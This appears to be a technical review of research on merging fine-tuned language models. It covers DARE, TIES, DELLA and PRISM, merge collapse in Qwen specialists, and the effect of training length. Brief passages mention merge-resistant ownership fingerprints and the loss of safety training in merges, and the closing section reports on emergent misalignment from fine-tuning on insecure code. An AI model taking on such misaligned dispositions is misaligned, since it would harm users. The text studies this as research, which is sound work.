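Any selective effect must come from how many weights each behaviour depends on. Suppose a bad habit depends equally on nine entries, and the drop rate is 0.9. There is a 39% chance that all nine are dropped. There is also a 39% chance that exactly one remains, and its enlarged value produces 1.1 times the original effect. In the other 23% of cases, the effect is at least 2.2 times the original. A skill that depends equally on thousands of entries would stay close to its original strength. Random dropping can therefore remove a concentrated defect or make it worse, and the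 same applies to a skill stored in a few weights.

Zhou and Rodolà's experiments on misaligned adapters come closest to testing whether DARE would remove a defect sooner than a useful skill. Random dropping weakened broad misalignment more than the narrow bad advice, but both behaviours were harmful, so the experiments did not compare a defect with a useful skill.

Yu and colleagues measured only skills, as did Deng and colleagues. *MergePrint* (2024) applies DARE, among other methods, to models with fingerprints planted to identify their owner. These fingerprints are designed to resist merging, so their survival would be weak evidence that accidental defects also survive. Lee and colleagues, who did not measure safety either, warn that pruning updates could remove fragile safety training or amplify biases that conflict across specialists.

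### Failures in 2026

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight specialists, each trained on a different text classification task, and repeated this for eight base models. DARE had the largest mean loss of the five merging methods on six of the eight base models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the merged model lost a mean of 62.6% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 17.4% for plain averaging. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tasks.

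| Task | Specialist | Plain average | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Implication, three answers (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 27.0 |
| Implication, two answers (RTE) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 47.7 |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 43.7 |

CoLA and SST-2 each have two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of the examples right. A score of zero suggests that the merged model had stopped giving answers in a usable form. DARE was the best of the five methods on WNLI, but its score of 43.7% is still worse than guessing.

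The variance formula shows why DARE could work poorly when many specialists are merged. Suppose eight updates have equal length and point in unrelated directions. For any one task, the other seven updates add up to a disturbance with seven times the squared length of that task's own update. At a drop rate of 0.9, DARE adds noise with 9 × 8 = 72 times that squared length. *DPPA* (2024), which proposes a rival pruning method, also reports that adding a specialist from a third domain made DARE's results much worse. But the effect also depends on how much noise the network can tolerate. On T5-XL, the largest of three T5 models that Cao and colleagues tested, DARE's mean loss was 21.2%, close to the plain average's 20.0%.

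For a mathematics and a coding specialist built on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues measured the size of the merged update directly. At a drop rate of 0.9, it was 2.85 times as long as the plain average of the same two task vectors. Noise accounts for all of the extra length. If h is the share of the mean squared update that survives averaging, then the expected squared length after DARE, relative to the plain average, is

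1 + [p/(1 − p)] / (K × h)

For this pair h is 0.63, so the ratio is 1 + 9/(2 × 0.63) = 8.1, and its square root is 2.85.

This merge scored zero on all four coding tests, but so did the plain average, TIES and DELLA (a variant of DARE). These tests therefore cannot show that DARE was worse. DARE did worse than the plain average on six broader tests, where the mean score was 68.0 for the base, 49.5 for the plain average and 30.0 for DARE. Lowering the drop rate to 0.5, which by the same formula makes the update only 1.34 times as long as the plain average, raised DARE's score to 39.2. At the higher drop rate, the merge did poorly even though it avoided nearly all collisions. Of the weights it could have changed, DARE changed only 19%, and the two specialists' updates overlapped at about 1%.

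### Repairs for large updates and high drop rates

Deng and colleagues changed the rescaling step. They divide the remaining entries by a number q that is larger than 1 − p, which makes the noise smaller but also shrinks the expected update. If S is the squared effect of the full update on a neuron's output and N is the variance that standard DARE adds, multiplying DARE's result by a factor a gives an expected squared error of

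(1 − a)²S + a²N

The best choice is a = S/(S + N), so the update should be smaller when there is more noise. Choosing a merge coefficient involves the same compromise between dilution and disturbance. For BERT's sentiment task with 99% of the entries dropped, the best q was about 0.033. This makes the remaining entries 30 times as large instead of 100 times, so the expected update is 30% of its original size.

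Their other repair adds a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the weights close to the base, so DARE has less to amplify. The table gives BERT's scores at a drop rate of 0.99. The grammaticality score is a correlation, so guessing scores about zero.

| Method | Grammaticality | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing dropped | 56.2 | 90.3 |
| DARE | 4.3 | 51.0 |
| Adjusted q | 49.0 | 85.6 |
| Adjusted q, separately for each layer | 53.1 | 89.6 |
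| Penalty during fine-tuning, then DARE | 57.2 | 88.2 |

The adjusted q helped less with mathematical reasoning. With 99% of the update's entries dropped, it raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score from zero to 34.9, compared with 65.5 before dropping. Developers who download finished models cannot use the penalty. For models with large updates, Deng and colleagues recommend dropping the smallest entries instead of random ones. On the model whose weights had moved by 0.017, this kept the score at 61.0 with 30% of the entries dropped, compared with zero under DARE. These experiments pruned single models, so they do not show how much the repairs would improve a merge.

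DELLA, the method in *DELLA-Merging* (Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024), also drops entries at random, but it ranks them by size and gives the smaller ones a higher chance of being dropped. This reduces the noise. For example, with two entries of 0.010 and 0.001 and a drop rate of 0.5 for both, DARE's total variance is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Drop rates of 0.2 for the large entry and 0.8 for the small one remove the same number on average, but the variance falls to 0.29 × 10⁻⁴ if each remaining entry is divided by its own chance of being kept.

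Across merges of instruction, mathematics and code models, DELLA scored on average 1.2 points higher than DARE, 3.6 higher than TIES and 11.1 higher than task arithmetic without pruning. On Lee and colleagues' pair of specialists, DELLA scored 60.3 on the six broader tests, twice what DARE scored at a drop rate of 0.9. TIES, which drops nothing at random, scored 61.1. Both DELLA and TIES scored well below the base model.

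## A mathematics model and a coding model whose average collapses

Merging a mathematics model and a coding model with DARE, DELLA or TIES produced a model that scored below the base model. Lee and colleagues made this pair the main case in a study of merge collapse and asked whether a developer could have predicted the failure from the weights alone. Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B and went through continued pretraining, which is long further training on a large body of text from one field.

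The merge had four steps:

1. Shorten the longer task vector to the length of the shorter one. For this pair the factor was 0.84.
2. Average the two task vectors.
3. Multiply this mean by a merge coefficient c, which is 1/K for K specialists and so 0.5 here.
4. Add the result to the base, but only in its feed-forward layers. The attention layers and all other parts keep the base's weights.

Steps 2 and 3 each halve an update, so the merged model gets about a quarter of each specialist's changes, compared with half in a true plain average. Lee and colleagues call this weaker version plain averaging, and it produced the mean of 49.5 in their comparison with DARE.

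| Test | Base | Mathematics specialist | Coding specialist | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.8 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 22.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 51.4 | 49.2 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 55.6 | 47.9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 67.0 | 58.8 | 66.4 | 55.4 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 77.0 | 68.4 | 72.0 | 66.6 |
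| Mean | 68.0 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

The merge scored lower than both specialists on five of the six tests. This contradicts Zaman and colleagues' assumption that a merge scores between its worst and best constituents. School mathematics accounts for more than half of the drop in the mean score from the base model's 68.0. It is the only test on which a model writes out its working, so small errors at each step can add up to a wrong answer.

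Applying the full mean update (c = 1) lowered the six-test mean further, to 28.8, only a little above guessing. The merged model also solved none of the school mathematics problems in a separate test of written answers.

*FroM* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same failure in instruction-tuned versions of the two specialists. With a task-arithmetic coefficient of 1, which adds both updates in full, the merged model solved 0.4% of the school problems, compared with 75.7% for the mathematics specialist. Most of its answers were incoherent or irrelevant. The exact scores may be unreliable, because the unmerged mathematics specialist scored only 1.1% on a harder set of problems, which suggests that the test format did not suit it.

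### A score computed before merging

Lee and colleagues measure interference at a weight by I, the variance of the specialists' changes to it. To split it into cancellation and dispersion, they add up the positive changes to a weight (Pos) and the sizes of the negative ones (Neg), and take

cancellation = (2/K) × (the smaller of Pos and Neg)², up to a maximum of I

The rest of the interference is dispersion, which includes changes that only one specialist made. Suppose one specialist changes a weight by 3 and another changes it by −1. The squares of the changes average 5 and the square of their mean is 1, so I = 4. The smaller of Pos and Neg is 1, so cancellation is 1 and dispersion is 3. Lee and colleagues write ρ for cancellation's share of the interference across all the merged weights.

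Their warning score is

score = c × √(I/K)

with I averaged over the merged weights. Under a simple noise model, in which the specialists' disturbances have mean zero, are unrelated to each other and have the same variance v throughout a layer, a merge adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of c√(v/K). Nobody can observe v directly, so Lee and colleagues use I in its place.

That substitution counts every difference between the specialists as noise. The score rises when only one specialist has a coding skill, but a harmful change that is identical in both adds nothing to it, however large. The score also underestimates v, by half for two specialists, because it measures each one's distance from the pair's own mean.

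The mathematics and coding pair has a score of 0.00425, which implies that the two models' changes to a given weight typically differed by about 0.024. In most of the fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues studied, each weight had changed by less than 0.002.

### Twenty-two merges

Lee and colleagues call a merge destructive if its perplexity exceeds 100 or its mean on six tests is more than 10 points below the base model's. They call it harmless if the mean is no more than one point below the base model's, and none of their merges fell in between. They first measured nine merges and set a threshold of 0.0019, between the scores of the harmless and destructive ones. They then used the same threshold to predict the outcomes of 14 more merges and got 12 right.

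Their main results cover 22 merges from four model families, seven of which were destructive. The score flagged five of the destructive merges and none of the 15 harmless ones. The table lists all seven destructive merges, then two of the harmless ones. R1-Distill is a reasoning model, and Math-PRM is a reward model for mathematics.

| Merge | Score × 1,000 | ρ | Base | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
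| Japanese + biomedical, 1.5B | 5.19 | 0.34 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics + coding, 1.5B | 4.94 | 0.25 | 56.3 | 37.1 |
| Mathematics + coding, 7B | 4.25 | 0.29 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| R1-Distill + coding, 7B | 4.24 | 0.29 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Math-PRM + coding, 7B | 4.17 | 0.29 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics + finance, 7B | 0.65 | 0.04 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Coding + instruction-tuned coding, 7B | 0.19 | 0.01 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
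| DeepSeek mathematics + chat, 7B | 0.23 | 0.35 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Eight fine-tunes by Lee and colleagues, 7B | 0.003 | 0.72 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

The score predicted 12 of the 14 merges correctly, but predicting "harmless" every time would have been right for nine. It correctly flagged three of the five harmful merges. Two of those three combined the same coding specialist with models that are probably close relatives of the mathematics specialist, since their scores are almost identical to the original pair's. The third was the Japanese and biomedical pair, which Lee and colleagues trained further until it crossed the threshold. All seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models, so nobody yet knows whether the same threshold works for other families.

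The step that equalises the lengths of the updates may be why some of the merges were harmless. When Lee and colleagues merged the mathematics specialist with a medical fine-tune, the score was about a fiftieth of the score with the coding specialist. The medical model had changed far less, so the procedure cut the mathematics update to a small fraction of its length. The merged model scored 68.0, almost the same as the base's 68.1, but it contained very little of the mathematics update.

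Adding Qwen's general instruction-tuned model to the failing pair also produced a harmless three-way merge, with a mean of 68.6. Without equal lengths, including the instruction-tuned model did not prevent a collapse. When Li and colleagues added its full update to that of the instruction-tuned mathematics model, the score on school mathematics fell to 19.0, from 79.1 for the instruction-tuned model alone. Equalising lengths can also remove a gain. A merge of three Llama specialists scored 60.0 with this step and 62.0 without it, against 60.2 for the base model.

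### Two collapses without disagreement

The score missed two pairs, the mathematics and finance models and the coding specialist with its instruction-tuned version. In each pair, the changes to the two models were large and almost the same. The published figures imply that disagreement made up less than 2% of the squared changes in the mathematics and finance pair and less than 0.2% in the coding pair.

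The mean of two nearly identical task vectors is nearly identical to either one. With c = 0.5, merging the two coding models is therefore nearly the same as adding half of the coding specialist's update to the base's feed-forward layers. The merged model scored 39.3, compared with 68.1 for the base and 64.8 for the coding specialist. The noise model predicts almost no disturbance here, because the specialists hardly differ.

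One possible cause is a loss barrier between the base and the specialist. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) tested for this by moving all of a model's blocks together along the straight line to its base. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics and coding specialists, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats. A rise of 6.7 nats multiplies perplexity by about 800. The instruction-tuned models had no barrier. These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' suspicion that extensive training had broken the linear mode connectivity of the Qwen specialists.

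Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found milder damage when they mixed the 7-billion-parameter base with its coding specialist at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Across a broad set of tests, the two mixes scored 56.0 and 53.9, against 58.0 for the base and 54.0 for the specialist. The loss was clearer in mathematics, where the mixes scored 45.0 and 39.9, against 44.9 for the base and 58.9 for the specialist. They suggest that the models' weights had drifted farther than in most merging studies. Their mixes don't include the midpoint, where a barrier would often be highest.

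The collapse may also come from merging only the feed-forward layers. The coding specialist learned its feed-forward changes together with changes to its attention layers, but Lee and colleagues' merge left the attention changes out. Half of the feed-forward update might do less harm alongside half of the attention update. Lee and colleagues found little difference between merges with and without attention, but they tested this only for their repair method, which changes the base very slightly.

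Continued pretraining does not always make averaging fail. *Diffract* (2026) studied mixtures of models that had each trained further on a different field, such as mathematics or code, for 10 or 20 billion tokens. The mixtures improved with the size of the base model and the length of its original pretraining, but they still did worse than a model trained on the combined data.

### Why sign conflicts pointed the wrong way

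Lee and colleagues found less sign conflict in destructive merges than in harmless ones, the reverse of what we would expect if opposite signs cause much of the damage in merging, as TIES assumes. They compared measures by the chance that a randomly chosen destructive merge has a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chance was 0.25 for ρ and 0.08 for incoherence, which is the share of the squared changes that averaging removes. Incoherence is a close stand-in for sign disagreement, since the two matched almost perfectly across the layers of the mathematics and coding merge.

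Ordinary fine-tunes conflict a great deal because their updates are mostly unrelated. If two updates are unrelated and their entries follow a bell curve, their signs differ at half of the weights and ρ is about 0.36. Six of the 11 harmless two-model merges had values between 0.32 and 0.35, close to this chance level. The mathematics and coding specialists had moved partly in the same direction, so their signs differed at only 42% of the weights. The coding specialist and its instruction-tuned version hardly conflicted.

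Merging more models also raises ρ, but doesn't necessarily do harm. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned eight specialists with the same recipe. As they went from merging two of them to merging all eight, ρ rose from 0.34 to 0.70, but every merge stayed within a point of the base.

Sign measures also don't account for the size of the changes. A pair of 0.0001 and −0.0001 counts as the same conflict as a pair of 0.02 and −0.02, which are 200 times as large. Two small updates can have opposite signs at every weight and still barely affect the model.

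These results don't show that sign conflict protects a merge. Nearly all of the destructive merges involve the same few Qwen specialists, whose updates were large and happened to agree in sign more often than chance would predict. Among pairs with equally large updates, more conflict might do more damage, but the 22 merges include too few such pairs to test this.

### Large updates or conflicting updates?

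Interference combines how far the specialists moved with how much they disagreed. To distinguish these two factors, Lee and colleagues put other quantities into the same formula. The total squared change, which counts movement regardless of agreement, correctly separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases. Its lowest value for a destructive merge was 21 times its highest for a harmless one. The square of the mean change, which measures what remains after averaging, separated them just as well.

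Interference did slightly worse. It was higher for the destructive merge in 103 of the 105 possible pairs of one destructive and one harmless merge. Specialists that have moved a long way tend to have both large disagreements and large common changes, so any of the three quantities works as a warning. The evidence therefore does not single out disagreement as the cause of collapse, and the two collapses without disagreement are evidence against it. In favour of interference, Lee and colleagues used it to predict outcomes in advance, whereas they compared the alternatives after seeing the outcomes. But a threshold on total size could have caught both merges that interference missed.

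The results for the mathematics and coding pair also depend heavily on the size of the update. Lee and colleagues report the length of each method's update relative to the mean update. Multiplying this ratio by the coefficient puts the methods on one scale, where 1 is the length of the full mean update.

| Method and coefficient | Length of the update added | Six-test mean |
|---|---|---|
| TIES, 0.3 | 0.24 | 66.1 |
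| Averaging, 0.3 | 0.30 | 63.4 |
| TIES, 0.5 | 0.40 | 61.1 |
| Averaging, 0.5 | 0.50 | 49.5 |
| TIES, 0.7 | 0.56 | 49.3 |
| Averaging, 0.7 | 0.70 | 35.1 |
| TIES, 1 | 0.80 | 30.4 |
| Averaging, 1 | 1.00 | 28.8 |

The score falls as the update gets longer, whichever method produced it. At a shared coefficient of 0.5, TIES beats averaging by almost 12 points, but its update is also a fifth shorter. An average with an update of length 0.50 scores almost the same as a TIES merge with one of length 0.56. Most of the apparent benefit of resolving signs may therefore come from changing the base model less. Model Stock, which chooses its coefficient from the angle between the updates, fits the same pattern, scoring 53.2 with an update of length 0.46.

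### Averaging first and shrinking afterwards

Lee and colleagues' repair, PRISM, makes the merged update much smaller. TIES and DARE prune each task vector before combining them, whereas PRISM averages first:

1. Equalise the lengths of the task vectors and average them.
2. In each layer, set a threshold λ = √I × √(2 ln n), where n is the number of merged weights in the layer.
3. Set every averaged change smaller than λ to zero, and bring the others closer to zero by λ.
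4. If less than 0.1% of the changes in a weight matrix survive, lower the threshold to the smallest of the top 0.1% and repeat step 3.
5. Multiply the result by c and add it to the base.

With a threshold of 0.05, for example, changes of 0.08 and −0.03 become 0.03 and 0. The threshold comes from a standard method for removing noise from signals. PRISM skips the shrinking when ρ is below 0.1, on the grounds that the interference is then mostly dispersion and may contain useful skills. It therefore doesn't change either of the collapses that the warning score missed.

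For the five flagged merges, PRISM brought the mean to within half a point of the base's. On the mathematics and coding pair it scored 67.8, compared with the base's 68.0. But measured interference had little effect on how much PRISM shrank this merge. The factor √(2 ln n) is about 6 for a layer of this size, which puts the threshold at nearly five times the typical size of an averaged change. So few changes passed the threshold that step 4 applied in every layer, and PRISM kept only the largest 0.1% of changes and shrank them. Doubling or tripling λ would therefore have given exactly the same model.

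The resulting update was only 2.2% as long as the one it replaced. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a control that shrinks the averaged update to the same length by multiplying every entry by one small number. It scored 68.1. Almost any merge with an update this short would stay near the base, so PRISM's six-test score is not evidence that PRISM separates useful changes from noise.

The shrinking in step 3 matters as well as the selection. When Lee and colleagues applied the same threshold but kept the surviving changes at full size, the update was nearly six times as long as PRISM's and the mean fell to 63.4. Most of the loss was again on tests that require written answers.

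PRISM did better than the control at coding under one set of prompts and scoring rules. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it scored 65.9, compared with 62.2 for the control and 62.8 for the base. Its lead over the control there is only six problems, but it also led on the three other coding tests in that evaluation, by 1.6 to 2.1 points over the control. Choosing which changes to keep may therefore have preserved a little of the coding specialist's skill.

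### How much specialist skill survived

A second evaluation, with different prompts, gave a less favourable result. In the table, MATH is a set of competition problems and MBPP is another set of programming exercises.

| Model | School mathematics | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 | 63.8 |
| Mathematics specialist | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 | 56.2 |
| Coding specialist | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
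| Averaging, c = 0.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 27.4 |
| PRISM, c = 0.5 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |

PRISM avoided the collapse, but it scored lower than the base on all four tests. The mathematics specialist had gained 15.4 points over the base on MATH, but the PRISM merge lost that gain and scored 8 points below the base. School mathematics would not have revealed the lost gain, because the base was already as good at it as the specialist.

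Scaling up the shrunken update did not restore the specialists' skills. When Lee and colleagues raised PRISM's coefficient from 0.5 to 1, its scores fell to 12.6 on MATH and 39.0 on HumanEval. Lowering the coefficient to 0.3 raised the MATH score only to 32.6, still below the base model's.

Lee and colleagues also tried a greedy soup, which adds a specialist only if doing so improves the merged model's predictions on a sample of ordinary text. It rejected both specialists and returned the base model unchanged. In this evaluation, the base model scored higher than PRISM on both MATH and HumanEval. For this pair, a developer who needs both skills would do better to keep the two specialists separate.

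## Specialists that were fine-tuned for too long

The mathematics and coding specialists whose average collapsed had both undergone long further training. Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, tested the effect of training length directly. They fine-tuned CLIP on the eight image tasks from the task arithmetic experiments, and T5 and BERT on seven language tasks, for between a few steps and 2,048 steps. They then merged specialists trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the merged models' mean accuracy.

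| Specialists | Merging method | Best accuracy | Steps at the best | Accuracy at 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, all weights trained | Plain average | 65.9 | 2,048 | 65.9 |
| | Task arithmetic | 72.7 | 256 | 69.8 |
| | TIES | 75.8 | 256 | 73.8 |
| Small CLIP, LoRA | Plain average | 65.4 | 128 | 60.3 |
| | Task arithmetic | 67.0 | 128 | 61.1 |
| | TIES | 66.9 | 128 | 50.7 |
| T5-Base, all weights trained | Plain average | 65.2 | 1,024 | 65.0 |
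| | Task arithmetic | 73.7 | 256 | 70.1 |
| | TIES | 75.7 | 256 | 72.2 |

The LoRA specialists for the image tasks gained about one point on their own tasks after 128 steps, while their TIES merge lost 16 points. BERT was even more sensitive, and its TIES merge peaked at 69.0% after 32 steps, then fell to 58.5%. Larger CLIP and T5 models also merged worse after long training, though the large CLIP model's task arithmetic merge lost only 1.6 points.

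Horoi and colleagues retuned the merge coefficient, which multiplies the sum of the task vectors in task arithmetic, for every training length, so the decline doesn't come from keeping a coefficient that had become too large. They also compared the merged models' accuracy itself, not the share of the specialists' accuracy that the merged models kept. If barely trained specialists scored 60% and the merged model also scored 60%, that share would be perfect even though the merged model was inaccurate.

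Longer training hardly reduced the performance of the plain average of fully fine-tuned models, although this was the weakest method throughout. Averaging eight models keeps only an eighth of each update, and the larger updates from longer training may have partly offset this reduction.

### A few hard examples

Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to memorisation. They ranked the training images by difficulty, measured by how badly separate models trained for only 32 steps predicted them. After the first 100 steps of fine-tuning, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half of the total loss, so these images drove most of the later training.

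To find out whether the models were memorising them, they trained 40 more models per dataset and left a different random selection of easy, medium and hard images out of each. For every image they computed

memorisation = mean confidence in the right answer with the image in the training data − mean confidence without it

Easy images never scored above 0.01, and medium ones stayed near 0.05. Hard images scored 0.21 after 256 steps and 0.45 after 2,048. Over the same period, accuracy on the hardest tenth of the training images rose from 75.1% to 95.6%, while accuracy on test images rose by only 1.6 points.

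Merging then undid much of this late learning. More than half of the training images that the specialists classified correctly but the merged model misclassified were among the hardest 30%. This fits the idea that averaging erases what only one model memorised, but hard images usually have small margins, so they would be among the first to be misclassified whatever the cause.

Specialists share almost none of the images they memorise, so averaging should dilute this defect. But the updates that store those images also disturb the other tasks. Suppose late training doubles the length of all eight task vectors without adding much skill. At a fixed coefficient, each task now receives twice the disturbance from the other seven. Halving the coefficient would remove the extra disturbance, but it would also halve the early updates, which gave each specialist most of its skill.

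Merging the GPT-2 models that trained longest on news articles had both effects. The merged model forgot much of the unshared text, but it predicted new articles badly.

But hard examples are also useful. When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1% to 10% of the images from training, the merges consistently got worse. Some of what a specialist learns from unusual images evidently helps it with new ones.

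### More conflict or just larger updates?

Horoi and colleagues measured interference between the CLIP specialists in four ways, keeping only the largest 20% of changes in each task vector. All four measures rose with training.

| Measure | 4 steps | 256 steps | 2,048 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign conflicts, as a share of weights that either specialist changed | 7.2% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Share of one specialist's changed weights that another also changed | 26.1% | 28.8% | 29.5% |
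| Larger change divided by smaller, where both changed a weight | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
| "Variance" of the changes | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Task arithmetic and TIES worked best when the specialists were fine-tuned for 256 steps, and the first three measures barely changed after that. Sign conflicts became more common only because the specialists changed more of the same weights. When both specialists in a pair had made a large change to the same weight, the published averages imply that the signs of those changes differed about 48% of the time after 4 steps and 46% after 2,048.

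The fourth measure rose more than sixfold after 256 steps. But its formula assumes that the mean change at each weight is zero, so it actually measures the mean squared change, which would rise even if all eight specialists had made identical updates. The figures are therefore better evidence that the updates grew than that they conflicted more. Similarly, total size predicted the outcomes of Lee and colleagues' merges at least as well as disagreement did.

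Some of the harm may also come from the specialists themselves. Horoi and colleagues kept the adapters as separate modules, added a router to choose between them, and trained the whole system further. Models that started from overtrained adapters still finished about 2% less accurate.

A simple remedy is to stop training each specialist when its accuracy on held-out data levels off. For T5, this took 485 steps on average, with large differences between tasks, and the specialists were as accurate as after 1,024 steps. Merging these specialists instead of the 1,024-step ones raised accuracy from 70.9% to 75.0% with task arithmetic and from 72.2% to 76.9% with TIES, but lowered it from 65.2% to 63.4% with plain averaging.

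### A different result for TIES

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, recommend longer training for some merges. These Amazon researchers trained specialists in mathematics, coding, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety by fine-tuning LoRA adapters for three sizes of Qwen 3.5, each compressed to 4 bits per weight. They saved each specialist's adapter at eight points between 0.25 and 5 times T*, the number of training steps that gave that specialist the lowest loss on held-out data.

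Plain averaging did best with undertrained specialists, those trained for 0.25 to 0.75 times T*. Its scores had fallen by 14 to 23 points on average by 5 times T*, and the 4-billion-parameter merge fell from 64.8% to 20.3% on mathematics. TIES did best with overfitted specialists, trained for 1.5 to 5 times T* depending on the model's size. For the same 4-billion-parameter model, its mathematics score rose from 54.9% at T* to 66.7% at 3 times T*. DARE followed by TIES also tended to do better with overfitted specialists, though training length affected it less.

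Kozodoi and colleagues explain this with the decomposition that Ramé and colleagues derived for weight averages. As training continued past T*, bias fell, while variance and covariance rose. They argue that plain averaging passes the extra variance and covariance on to the merged model, whereas TIES and DARE first remove small or conflicting changes and so keep the lower bias. They compare this to a random forest, which averages decision trees that each fit their data very closely.

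They call the explanation a hypothesis, and one weakness is that some of the variance in this study reflects skill, not error. The trees in a random forest all learn the same task, so their disagreements are mostly errors. Here, variance measures how much the specialists' predictions differ, and a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist should differ because they learned different tasks.

The practical advantage of overfitting is also smaller than their conclusion suggests. The table gives mean accuracy on the four tasks other than safety. "Best" uses the best training length for each task separately, so no single merge had a higher mean.

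| Model size | Specialists at T* | Plain average, best | Task arithmetic at T* | Task arithmetic, best | TIES at T* | TIES, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 32.5 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 31.1 |
| 2 billion | 42.2 | 40.5 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 39.5 |
| 4 billion | 59.2 | 54.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 59.8 |

Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that merging overfitted specialists with TIES, with or without DARE, gives the best models at every size. But in their results, task arithmetic did better on the two larger models. On the 2-billion-parameter model, even task arithmetic at T* matched the best TIES scores.

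The case for TIES is stronger on safety, measured as the percentage of harmful requests that the merged model refused. Only one of the five specialists had trained for this, so a plain average keeps a fifth of that specialist's update. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the plain average never refused more than 25.5%, while TIES reached 68.5% with specialists trained to three times T*. On the 2-billion-parameter model, however, TIES's refusal rate fell from 36.0% at T* to 16.5% at three times T*.

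### Do the two studies conflict?

Long training harmed plain averages of LoRA adapters in both Horoi and colleagues' experiments and the Amazon study. The results for TIES differed: long training hurt it most in Horoi and colleagues' LoRA experiments but improved it in the Amazon study.

Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models, higher LoRA rank and constant learning rate may explain the difference. Rank alone is unlikely to explain it. Kozodoi and colleagues used rank 16, the lowest rank in a separate test by Horoi and colleagues, in which the lower ranks lost the most accuracy with long training. A constant learning rate alone doesn't explain it either, because Horoi and colleagues used one for T5, and its TIES merges still got worse.

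Differences in tuning are another possible reason. Horoi and colleagues chose a new coefficient and trimming level for TIES at each training length. Kozodoi and colleagues always kept half of the entries, and they describe searching for the best coefficient only for task arithmetic, not for TIES. If their TIES updates were too small at T*, longer training may have helped by enlarging them. A higher coefficient could have done the same without overfitting.

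The studies also measure training differently, one in steps and the other in multiples of T*, the point where validation loss is lowest. Accuracy can keep improving after T*, because a model can get more answers right while growing overconfident, which greatly increases the loss on its few mistakes. Some specialists trained past T* may therefore not have been overtrained in terms of accuracy.

Neither difference clearly resolves the disagreement, so a developer who uses TIES has reason to test merges of checkpoints from several points in training. The evidence for deliberate overfitting comes from one model family.

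In the Amazon study, the average loss barrier between pairs of specialists rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 nats even at five times T*. A barrier of 0.35 nats multiplies perplexity by 1.4, while the smallest barrier between the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen specialists and their base multiplies it by about 800.

### Training a pair until its merge fails

Lee and colleagues deliberately created a merge that failed. They continued pretraining two copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. At eight points during this training, they computed the warning score that rises as the specialists' updates disagree more.

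While the learning rate stayed the same, quadrupling the training text roughly doubled the score, so the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text. After each specialist had trained on a billion tokens, the score was 0.0007, well below the threshold of 0.0019, and the merged model got 55.4 on the six tests, compared with 56.1 for the base model. If the trend continued, the score would cross the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens per specialist.

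A random walk grows in the same way. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the squared distance from the start is proportional to the number of steps, so the distance grows as the square root of that number. Horoi and colleagues' image specialists come close to this pattern. Between 16 and 2,048 steps, a 128-fold increase in training, the mean squared change grew 77-fold.

Lee and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold and trained each specialist on about another billion tokens, rather than waiting for 7.5 billion. Both specialists improved in their own fields, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 on Japanese text and from 7.2 to 7.0 on biomedical abstracts. But the score rose to 0.0052, and the merged model fell to 35.8, 20.3 points below the base model. Lee and colleagues had predicted this failure before testing the merged model.

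The number of tokens only doubled in this second phase. At the original learning rate, the square-root trend would have given a score of about 0.001, still well below the threshold. The higher learning rate therefore caused most of the damage, and the distance the weights moved probably predicts that damage better than training time does. Lee and colleagues report test scores for the merge only at the end of each phase, so the experiment does not show where between 0.0007 and 0.0052 the merge began to fail.

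### Stopping before misalignment appears

Late in training, a model can also acquire a harmful disposition. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied when emergent misalignment appears during fine-tuning on insecure code. They tested only single models, so their results show when a specialist acquires the defect but not how merging affects it.

One study trained 12 open models twice each on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their copies in both runs, and three more did so in one. In five of these seven runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task of writing insecure code by the last checkpoint at which its alignment did not differ significantly from its copy's. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most affected model, had learned at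 least 93% of the task after 8 of the 40 training steps, before its misalignment appeared.

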